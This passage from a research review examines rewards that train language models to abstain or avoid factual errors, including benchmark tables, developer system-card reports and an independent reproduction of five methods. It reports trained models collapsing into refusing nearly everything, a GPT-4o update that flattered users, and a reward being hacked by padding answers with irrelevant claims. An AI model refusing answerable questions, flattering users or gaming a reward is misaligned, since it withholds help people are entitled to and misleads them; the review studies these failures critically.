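| *Enhancing Reliability*, Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 10% | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% | 0.4% → 25.7% | 34% → 61% |
| The same model, SimpleQA | 10% | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% | 26.7% → 85.2% | 4% → 12% |
| TruthRL, Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without documents | 50% | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 15.4% → 45.0% | 47% → 70% |
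| KnowRL, DeepSeek 7B, SimpleQA | 67% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 78.0% → 57.7% | 20.3% → 40.7% | 2% → 3% |
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 100% | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 8.4% → 55.2% | 22% → 40% |
| The same model, GPQA | 100% | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 1.2% → 27.5% | 49% → 61% |

*Enhancing Reliability*, from Peking University and Xiaomi, describes training on TriviaQA questions, prompts for long answers, and mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no answer. Even a 10% threshold led to frequent abstention. On SimpleQA, though, Qwen still gave about seven wrong answers for every right one. A 10% threshold permits that ratio, but few users would accept it.

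In the run with Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, the share of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 steps, while accuracy barely changed until later. Stopping such a run early would therefore produce a model that abstains more often but answers about as many questions correctly as before. The later gain in accuracy may not carry over to other subjects, since the training questions came from the same source as the test questions.

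Chen and colleagues report that Binary RAR produced 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA. These figures are drops in percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

The model trained with binary RAR still answered nearly half of the PopQA questions, although the reward's 100% threshold should favour abstaining on everything. A right answer and an "I don't know" earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither over the other within a group, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, which usually answered. Chen and colleagues credit this penalty with preserving accuracy. The balance between answering and abstaining is fragile because it depends on the strength of the penalty and the length of training as well as on the reward.

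The model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. It answered 20.6% of PopQA correctly when the prompt required a best guess and 18.0% when it could abstain, so it would have got roughly one in twenty of the declined questions right. On GPQA it would have got about one in six right, which is no better than blind guessing among four options. On both tests, forced-guess accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so training had not reduced the model's knowledge.

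### Collapse into refusal

Some training runs end with a policy that declines almost every question. When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL without its usual first stage of supervised training, refusals rose from 7.2% in the first fifth of training to 96.8% in the last. Runs with the supervised stage also collapsed into refusal when they used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the published one. Fixing a fault in the fact check's input didn't prevent the collapse, so the team attributes it to the learning rate and the missing supervised stage.

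With the supervised stage and the published learning rate, by contrast, refusals stayed at about 0.2% throughout, and the reward stayed near −0.64, although any refusal would have earned more. This is probably because GRPO can reinforce only the responses it samples, and at a refusal rate of 0.2%, only about 1.6% of groups of eight responses contain a refusal.

The same problem makes a collapse hard to reverse. When 96.8% of responses are refusals, about 77% of groups of eight contain only refusals, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Training therefore seldom rewards it for answering easy questions that it could get right.

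If a model has less than a 67% chance of being right on almost every training question, KnowRL's reward is highest when it declines them all, so refusing nearly everything isn't always a failure of training. It becomes harmful when the model also refuses questions it could answer. After R-Tuning on CRAG, for example, the Llama model refused 91.3% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% before training. The TruthRL model refused 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Developers can guard against such over-refusal by including questions that the model can answer and reporting accuracy on them next to the error rate.

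Tests made up only of unanswerable questions can't show whether a model refuses too often, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. In *Enhancing Reliability*, Qwen3-4B's score on unanswerable mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 74.2%. Its scores on competition mathematics are better evidence that it didn't just learn to refuse, since they stayed at 62.5% on the 2024 problems and fell only from 50.0% to 47.5% on the 2025 ones.

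### New subjects and new prompts

Caution carries over to new questions to some extent. TruthRL's Llama model abstained on 45% of CRAG questions when given no documents, and on 76% of questions in MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions require combining several facts. It was right on only 34% of the MuSiQue questions it attempted. Its reward favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so the model was still overconfident on the new set.

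The gap is wider on SimpleQA. Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with TruthRL's reward to compare it with KnowRL. The model got 1.3% of the questions right but attempted 62% of them, where a well-calibrated model would have declined nearly all. With KnowRL's higher threshold, it still attempted 59%. Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview refused more often with the lower threshold (41.7%) than with the higher one (37.7%). Other features of the training apparently matter more than the exact threshold, at least when a model can answer so few of the questions.

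Binary RAR's results are more encouraging here, because its training prompts were real user requests for factual content and its short-answer tests came from elsewhere. But the test prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, which may have affected the results a great deal. In one experiment in *Enhancing Reliability*, half of the training prompts contained such an instruction. When the team removed it from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before every conversation. That is easy to do, but the abstention rates in these studies may not hold when a user asks a question without the instruction.

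### Leaving doubtful claims out of long answers

In a long answer, a model needs to decide separately whether to include each piece of information. If it declines to write a whole biography because one date is uncertain, it also withholds the facts it could have given correctly. *Only Say What You Know*, published in May 2026, proposes calibration-aware generation, in which a reasoning model marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and bases its answer on the reliable steps.

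The method uses supervised training instead of a reward. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and a step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims meets a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer, dropping or softening anything that depends on unreliable steps. The model learns to produce both the reliability labels and the rewritten answer. For smaller models, a second stage uses a larger trained model as a teacher.

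The paper justifies the threshold with the same arithmetic as for short answers. If stating a true step gains u₁, stating a false one loses u₂ and leaving a step out gains nothing, the model should state a step when the probability that the step is true is at least u₂ / (u₁ + u₂). Among thresholds tested from 0.2 to 0.6, those from 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best results. But the results were measured by F1@K, which rewards detail, so a developer more worried about errors would want a higher threshold.

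The table averages five sets of prompts and leaves out the teacher stage.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: precision | Recall at K | F1@K | Llama-3.1-8B: precision | Recall at K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.5 |
| Abstaining from whole answers | 32.5% | 32.1% | 30.2 | 26.7% | 25.4% | 24.2 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2 | 63.0% | 80.6% | 68.0 |
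| Online, Binary RAR | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8 | 62.6% | 81.0% | 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 | 70.4% | 79.0% | 71.8 |

The low precision of whole-answer abstention seems to result from the scoring, since a refusal has no supported claims and appears to count as zero. If Qwen's remaining answers were as detailed as before, its recall implies that it refused about 60% of the prompts, which would put its precision on the rest at around 80%. Such a model is careful but refuses too often to be very useful.

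The comparison with online training is less reliable. Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision by only 2.4 points here, whereas Chen and colleagues cut the same model's error rate by 24 points on their own tests, so the Binary RAR run here may have been weak. VeriScore also supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so calibration-aware generation could have gained from being trained to match VeriScore's judgements.

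There is better evidence that the reliability labels have an effect. Training Qwen3-14B on the rewritten answers without the labels raised its F1@K on biographies from 43.5 to 48.1, and adding the labels raised it to 54.7. The team also flipped labels at random after training. Relabelling unreliable steps as "reliable" made answers longer, and relabelling reliable steps as "unreliable" made them shorter. This shows that the answer depends on the labels, a link that the work on rewards for reasoning steps did not test. However, the team measured only length, not whether the right claims were added or removed.

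Shorter answers are also the main drawback. The three Qwen models' final answers shrank by 56% to 63%. Qwen3-8B's recall fell only from 79.4% to 73.1%, or to 76.8% with the teacher stage, but recall is capped at K, so it can leave out much of the detail lost from the longest answers.

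## What developers report about models in use

Most of the experiments so far trained small models and compared different rewards. Companies that run widely used models often publish falling error rates without describing the reward behind them. Baichuan, however, described M3's factual reward and also trained a version of the model without that reward.

### Rewards that developers have described

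In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI confirmed that it used reinforcement learning from human feedback, but withheld the model's size, its data and further details of the training, citing competition and safety. The attached system card, a document on the model's risks and safety tests, gives more information about hallucination and describes two sources of preference pairs for the reward model.

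For factual errors, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and gathered additional labelled comparisons. For answers that were unfaithful to a supplied text, GPT-4 produced the pairs itself:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. It lists the hallucinations in its answer.
3. If it finds any, it rewrites the answer without them.
4. It checks the rewrite. If it finds no hallucinations, the original becomes the rejected answer and the rewrite becomes the chosen one. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

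The two answers in a pair differ mainly in their hallucinations, so they give the reward model a much clearer training signal than two unrelated answers would. Any error that GPT-4 does not detect when rewriting stays in both answers, and rewrites that only delete claims also train the reward model to prefer shorter text.

OpenAI reported that, on its internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding factual hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding unfaithful ones. GPT-4 was also more capable in many other ways, so the new preference pairs may explain only part of either gain.

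In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described training a judge to read an answer sentence by sentence and find factual claims that nothing in the context supports. The judge then served as a reward model during reinforcement learning. Moonshot based the judge on FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests whether long answers keep to a supplied document. Judges in that benchmark first disqualify answers that don't address the request, so a model can't score well with a short, evasive reply.

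Kimi K2 often works with search engines and other tools, and a judge of this kind can penalise it for reporting a result that no tool returned. The judge can't detect a false statement that the model quotes accurately from a web page. Moonshot didn't publish the judge's accuracy or results from a training run without it, so the size of its effect is unknown. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 mentions reward signals intended to reduce hallucination in answers based on retrieved documents, but doesn't explain how Alibaba computed them.

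In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate ratings, such as a thumbs up, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). One user reported that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medicine. This fits the evidence that preference data can teach a model to agree with people when they are wrong, and shows that the problem can reach a product with hundreds of millions of users.

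### How OpenAI graded GPT-5

The system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, contains one of the few published checks of a developer's grader against people. OpenAI gave GPT-5 prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The grader, a language model with web access, extracted the claims from each answer and looked for factual errors. People who independently assessed claims it had extracted agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

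An agreement of 75% is close to what Amatya and colleagues found for VeriScore. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed most factual errors. But the company itself decided who was right in the disputed cases, and it didn't publish how it chose the claims. The choice of claims matters because high agreement means little if errors are rare in the sample, as with the judge in RAGBench.

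OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on public prompts from FActScore and LongFact, the set of prompts for long answers that Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE. Here its older reasoning model o3 extracted the claims and used a browsing tool to check them in batches of ten. With browsing also enabled for the models under test, OpenAI measured these shares of false claims:

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
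|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking as o3's successor, so the comparison is between neighbouring generations. A grader is likely to miss errors it would make itself, which should have helped o3, so GPT-5's advantage is probably real. The low absolute rates are harder to interpret. ChatGPT's biographies had far more unsupported claims in the original FActScore study, but that study used Wikipedia alone and tested a model that couldn't search. The 1.0% rate therefore can't be compared with the FActScore results of the training experiments.

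### Fewer errors through abstention

Newer OpenAI models haven't always hallucinated less than older ones. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* reports that on SimpleQA in 2025, o1 hallucinated on 44% of questions, its successor o3 on 51% and the smaller o4-mini on 79%. Some observers blamed the training of reasoning models, but OpenAI said it needed more research to find the cause.

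The next generation of models reversed the rise on this test, mostly by declining to answer more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the figures for two small reasoning models. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
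| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The newer model's error rate was 49 percentage points lower, while its accuracy was only two points lower. Training with a reward for abstention can produce this pattern, as TruthRL did with a much smaller model. But OpenAI uses the table to argue that accuracy alone is a poor measure, and doesn't attribute the change to a particular reward. Supervised training on examples of a model admitting ignorance, or better calibration from initial training, could have had a similar effect.

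Error rates can also change without any new training method. o4-mini was wrong on 79% of SimpleQA questions in one account and 75% in the other. The test has more than 4,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain the four-point gap. The prompt, the grader or the version of the model may have differed.

### Error rates for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI measured the share of answers with any error and how often the model repeated the specific error the user had reported. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. The card plots the rates in a chart, but the accompanying text doesn't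 explain how the grader works, whether it can search the web or how often people agree with it.

OpenAI expects these rates to be much higher than those in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that are prone to hallucination. This selection can also bias the comparison between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each make an error in 10% of conversations, but in mostly different ones. If a developer tests both on the conversations in which the old model failed, the old model might repeat its mistake in half of them, while the new one would still fail in about 10%. The new model would look five times better without being any more accurate. How much this helped Astra depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

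The test also misses errors that users don't notice. Since people overlook more errors in assertive answers, flagged conversations probably underrepresent confident, plausible falsehoods, which may be the most harmful kind.

Astra's launch post gave a single hallucination rate, which changed twice in about a day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that the rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was therefore 66% lower than Sol's in the first and third versions, and 79% lower in the second. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the set-up and the run. Noise of that size is small on a test where models score 50%, but it is as large as Astra's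 entire hallucination rate.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't calculate a margin of error. For a rate of 4.2%, the margin would be about 1.8 percentage points with 500 independent items and about 0.6 with 5,000. Sol's rate was higher than Astra's by about eight points in the first and last versions and seven in the middle one, so readers can be more confident that Astra makes fewer errors on this test than about how many fewer.

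Later in September, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI trained them with methods similar to those used for Astra and carried over that model's advances in factuality. The description doesn't separate the reward from the rest of the training.

On 29 October, OpenAI replaced the 7 October version of Luna with one that gives shorter and less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart, according to Infobae. On health questions, answers were about 12% shorter on average, and the score, adjusted for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

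Shorter answers give a model fewer chances to make a mistake, so the rise in errors needs another explanation. Luna may have lost accuracy in a way similar to what Lamparth and colleagues saw under a length penalty, but the results don't identify what OpenAI changed in training. They do show that a developer can make a model less flattering without making it more accurate.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of third-party notes, summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The notes describe reducing hallucinations as a core training objective, but this doesn't establish whether Anthropic used example answers, preference pairs or a factuality reward. They distinguish factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, which are errors about the material given to the model, and report that Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

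### What else changes between releases

A model's error rate can vary with its reasoning effort, the amount of thinking it does before it answers. OpenAI began to plot results against reasoning effort in its preview card for GPT-5.6. For Astra, the reduction in errors was largest at the fastest settings, which use the least reasoning. The launch post gives the best score at any effort level, so people who use a faster setting may see more errors than that score suggests.

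OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises a significant step up in factuality. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes a test, which it attributes to OpenAI, in which Terra made far fewer errors at maximum effort than at low effort. Both settings used the same weights, trained with the same reward, so the difference came from how the model ran. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, treats Terra's low-effort error rate as the minimum that businesses should expect. The rate in business use is probably lower, because the test consists of prompts chosen to induce errors.

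A better search engine, or training that makes the model search more often, can also lower the error rate without any reward for factual accuracy, because a model that looks up a date doesn't need to remember it. New releases bring new training data too, and sometimes a different model size. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the initial training data to the grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Alignment in that passage covers much more than factual accuracy.

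The total fall in a model's error rate reveals little about how much the reward contributed. Suppose the rate falls from 12.2% to 4.2%. If longer thinking removed a third of the errors and better search removed a third of those left, the rate would fall to 5.4%, and everything else, including the reward, would account for only the last 1.2 points. If neither had any effect, the reward might account for all eight points. The published figures would be the same in both cases. Prasad and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing their trained weights without the probes.

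To isolate the effect of a reward, a developer has to train two versions of a model that differ only in that reward, then test both with the same search tools and thinking time. Baichuan's comparison came close to this, so the experiment is feasible at large scale, although it requires a second training run.

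## Independent reproductions of the published gains

Baichuan's comparison isolated the effect of its reward, but Baichuan also designed that reward. Most training experiments on factuality rewards were likewise run by the reward's designers. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues, from the company Factiverse and three European universities, published the first independent reproduction of five methods. These were FLAME, *FactAlign*, KnowRL, FAITH and the VeriScore reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. They first rebuilt each method as its paper describes it. Then they applied all five to the same model and tested the resulting models on the same questions with the same graders.

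None of the five reproduced in full, and on the shared test none clearly beat the untrained model.

### How FAITH works

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a model on short factual questions and tell it in each prompt how well it seems to know the answer. To find this out, they have the model answer each training question six times and take two measurements. Consistency is the share of the six answers that match the reference answer. Semantic entropy measures how far the answers differ in meaning:

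entropy = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. The entropy is 0 if all six answers mean the same thing, and about 0.64 if two meanings have probabilities of two thirds and one third. Together the measurements give four "knowledge states":

| | All six answers mean the same | The answers differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | Has knowledge, honest | Has knowledge, not honest |
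| None is right | Lacks knowledge, honest | Lacks knowledge, not honest |

"Honest" is a strange name for what this measures, since a model that gives the same wrong answer six times counts as honest.

The model first learns from the reference answers, with the state written into the prompt in words. PPO then trains it with a reward model that imitates this formula:

reward = correctness + state term

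Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the state term is +2, +1, −1 or −2. The state term is the same for every answer to a given question, so a right answer always earns exactly one point more than a wrong one. PPO's value function can learn to predict the state term from the prompt, which would largely cancel the term's effect on training. A refusal matches no reference answer, so it earns the same as a wrong answer. That puts the abstention threshold at 0%, although Dong and colleagues want the model to refuse questions it can't answer and count correct refusals in one of their two measures.

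When the trained model is in use, a second model predicts the state, and a third revises the answer after reading three Wikipedia passages.

For Llama 3 8B, the share of known questions answered correctly averaged 74.3% over three question sets, compared with 61.5% after ordinary supervised training. Supervised training with the states in the prompt contributed 10.8 points of that 12.8-point gain, PPO 1.5 and the Wikipedia revision 0.5. Dong and colleagues credit their reward because another method gained less from PPO with a plain right-or-wrong reward, but that PPO run also started from a different supervised model.

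### Each method in its original set-up

The table compares the main published results with the reproduced ones.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore, gain over the standard recipe | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against the standard recipe | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| *FactAlign*, Gemma-2B retrained | F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA, right when answering | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
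| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, PPO stage only | Known questions answered correctly | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME beat ordinary DPO on factuality mostly because its preference training lowered factuality less. Ordinary DPO lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's FActScore from 53.9 to 51.6, while FLAME's version lowered it from 54.6 to 54.2. FLAME therefore finished only 0.3 points above a model with ordinary supervised training and no preference training. The low win rate is harder to interpret because FLAME's developers released no code or reward models, so Amatya and colleagues had to build substitutes. They also used a newer judge because the original is no longer available.

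*FactAlign* has the best result of the five, though only for the Llama 3 8B model that its developers released. On 190 prompts, that model's F1@100 was 2.7 points higher than its starting model's, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.2. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The gain was about the same when the checker used Wikipedia instead of web search. It is smaller than the 7.3 points in the original paper, but a second team has measured a real reduction in unsupported claims.

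Amatya and colleagues didn't reproduce *FactAlign*'s gains when they retrained Gemma-2B, but they left out the general preference data. *FactAlign*'s own experiment without that data had also shown a small decline. The Gemma-2B result confirms that the data matters, but it doesn't test the full method.

KnowRL's published score reproduced closely, but the reproduced score rests on only two correct answers. Out of 500 SimpleQA questions, the model got 9 right before training and 2 right after it. Refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, so the trained model attempted only about 35 questions. Its score, the share of attempted questions it got right, therefore rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, and one more right answer would have added nearly three points. Refusing is sensible for a model that knows so few of the answers, and false answers fell from about 440 to 33. But because the score leaves out refusals,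 it makes the change look like a gain in knowledge. The refusal rate is also more than twice the 40.7% that Ren and colleagues reported on 300 SimpleQA questions, so either the test settings differ or the released weights come from another run.

FactGRPO was trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number. Its average reward rose only slightly, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Before evaluating the model, Amatya and colleagues predicted a gain far below the published one. The number of supported claims fell slightly, whereas the Meta team had reported an increase.

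The FAITH reproduction used 10,000 of the 93,904 training prompts and left out the Wikipedia revision. PPO improved results on two of the four question sets, made almost no difference on the third and slightly worsened results on the fourth. The model almost never refused to answer, although the state predictor classed between 17% and 56% of the questions in each set as unknown. A reward with a 0% abstention threshold would produce this behaviour.

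### All five on the same model

In the second stage, Amatya and colleagues applied every method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For the short tests, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions. For the long tests, VeriScore scored responses to 495 biography prompts and 253 fact-seeking instructions known as Alpaca-Fact.

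VeriScore counts any supported claim, even one unrelated to the question. The team therefore added a relevance filter, which uses a language model to exclude claims irrelevant to the prompt from the supported total. The last two columns of the table use this filter. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

| Method | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: precision | Biographies: filtered F1@20 | Alpaca-Fact: filtered F1@19 |
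|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| *FactAlign* | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 0.291 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 0.342 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.036 | 0.012 |

FactGRPO's filtered F1 on biographies is 0.017 above the untrained model's, but this gain loses significance if K rises even slightly, from 20 to 23. The only other statistically significant gain is FAITH's, which results from its one-sentence answers. The reward probably didn't cause FactGRPO's gain, because without the filter its score fell from 0.394 after the supervised stage to 0.383 after reinforcement learning. However, when the team checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search,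 FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the untrained model's.

The supervised stages explain most of the differences in the table. For the four methods with their own supervised stage, later training changed accuracy on the short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points. FactGRPO's reinforcement learning corrected 38 TruthfulQA answers but made 42 correct ones wrong. Its large increase in wrong SimpleQA answers had already appeared after the supervised stage, when 53.0% were wrong. FLAME's smaller share of wrong answers also appeared at its supervised stage. The benchmark therefore compares sets of example answers more than rewards, and the finding that online and offline training perform alike has the same weakness.

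The filter makes mistakes too. In the audit of VeriScore, the two annotators also judged relevance. Where they agreed with each other, they agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed. For the methods that write long answers, filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. The true effect of irrelevant claims is probably smaller, because the filter also removed relevant ones.

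### High rewards without better answers

FactGRPO's main reward term is S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. It counts all supported claims equally, whether or not they are relevant. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it might not have any information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the main term. If the model had stopped after the disclaimer, it would have made no claims and scored 0. A relevant biography with half of its claims supported would score about 0.5. The relevance term can add at most 0.1, so the answer about garden designers would still score higher than the biography.

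The Suarez answer comes from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the full reward and found no measurable benefit. In the new run, 36% of biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim, and the average reward rose with the number of such claims.

They describe this as reward hacking. The formula clearly allows it, but the evidence that it happened during training is weak. The reward hardly rose, and the 36% rate is the lowest among the methods that write long answers, the highest being about 46%. Irrelevant claims seem to be an existing tendency of this Llama model that the reward fails to discourage.

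FAITH's high precision on biographies comes from their extreme brevity. The untrained model's biographies averaged 274 words, but supervised training on short reference answers cut the average to three, and PPO left it there. These three-word biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average, so recall was close to zero. The grading rule may add to the problem because it accepts any answer that contains the reference answer or is contained in it, so a fragment can count as correct.

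The biography test is somewhat unfair to FAITH, because Dong and colleagues define their task as answering questions briefly. They do, however, present the method as a way to make language models more factual in general. SimpleQA is closer to what the model was trained on. The model answered every SimpleQA question and got 95.1% wrong.

KnowRL also trained on short questions, and two parts of its reward stop working on long prompts. The format term checks for tags that the model doesn't produce, and the fact check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, but ordinary questions don't include one. KnowRL's biographies contained more claims than any other method's and had significantly lower precision than the untrained model's. Refusals on SimpleQA hardly changed in this run, unlike in the released model.

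### Scoring every answer with every reward

Amatya and colleagues then scored each model's answers with each method's reward. If training works as intended, a model should at least score higher than the untrained one on the reward it was trained with. They left out FAITH's answers because three of the rewards were calculated per thousand words, and its answers were too short for those scores to be meaningful.

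Only two of the remaining four models clearly passed this test. FactAlign's answers made a small but significant gain of 0.05 on its own reward. FactGRPO's gained 1.03 on its own, mostly because that reward gives −1 to any answer without the required format, which no other model had learned. FLAME's answers scored significantly lower than the untrained model's on FLAME's own reward, and KnowRL's scored about the same as the untrained model's on KnowRL's. The rewards also gave conflicting results. FactGRPO's answers had the highest filtered F1 on biographies but scored worse than the untrained model's on all four other rewards.

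Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards measure format, length or brevity more than factuality, and the disagreement between rewards supports this. But the low scores of FLAME and KnowRL on their own rewards could also be explained by training that was too light to have much effect. If a policy hasn't learned to earn more of a reward, its answers can't show whether doing so would have improved them.

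### How far to trust the reproduction

The benchmark was sensitive enough to detect a difference of 0.017 in F1, so it would almost certainly have shown a 21-point rise in biography precision like the one the Meta team reported. The training is more open to doubt. All the runs on the shared model took about 140 GPU-hours, while the Meta team used 40 high-end GPUs for FactGRPO alone. LoRA can match full training on some tasks, but a small adapter and a tenth of the steps may not be enough here. Each method was also run only once, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

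The shared test also changed FLAME, whose supervised stage is meant to train a model on answers it wrote itself. Amatya and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.1-8B on reused answers from Llama-2-70B. This breaks FLAME's central principle, so the result is little evidence for or against that principle.

Some of the difficulty comes from the original papers. FLAME has no public code. FAITH's released settings train the reward model for one pass through the data instead of the two given in the paper, and run less than a quarter of the PPO training the paper describes. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about such discrepancies, but only FAITH's developers had replied by the time Amatya's paper appeared. The developers supplied missing data for the Wikipedia revision, but too late for the experiments, and confirmed that they had lost the settings for Llama 3. Replies from the other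 four groups could still explain some of the failures.

The reproduction is therefore good evidence that these gains are hard to obtain from the published descriptions with a modest budget and a different model, but weak evidence that the original gains were not real. Amatya and colleagues accept much of this, and write that longer training, larger models or full fine-tuning might give different results.

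### Earlier rewards as baselines in later papers

Other teams have trained with some of the same rewards as baselines for their own new methods. *Only Say What You Know* has the fullest comparison, using the VeriScore reward with detail and relevance terms on five models. The next table compares its biography results with those of the original and the reproduction. The papers' checkers use different language models, so absolute levels differ and only the changes are comparable.

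| Source | Model | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.9% | 47.1% |
| Amatya and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8% | 36.9% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 44.2% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 28.1% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-4B | 26.3% | 23.1% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-8B | 30.7% | 29.7% |
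| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-14B | 35.8% | 36.5% |

Neither later team came close to the original gain. The difference is even larger on Factory-Hard, where precision more than doubled for the Meta team but fell from 58.9% to 50.1% in the re-run with Llama-3.1-8B. The re-run measured changes for both Llama models from a baseline taken after a first round of supervised training, so its results exclude whatever that stage contributed, while the Meta team's include it.

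The two later teams found different effects on how detailed the answers were. FactGRPO's answers had slightly fewer supported claims in the reproduction, while in *Only Say What You Know* the average recall of both Llama models rose by 10 to 13 points. F1@K also rose for both models, but precision stayed flat for the larger and fell by two points for the smaller, so both probably made more unsupported claims than before.

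Binary RAR did no better in the same paper. Qwen3-4B's average precision went from 55.1% to 54.9%, whereas the original run had cut the model's error rate by over 40%. Both of the paper's results come from a rival team, which had less reason to tune the older rewards than its own method and hadn't released its code when the paper appeared.

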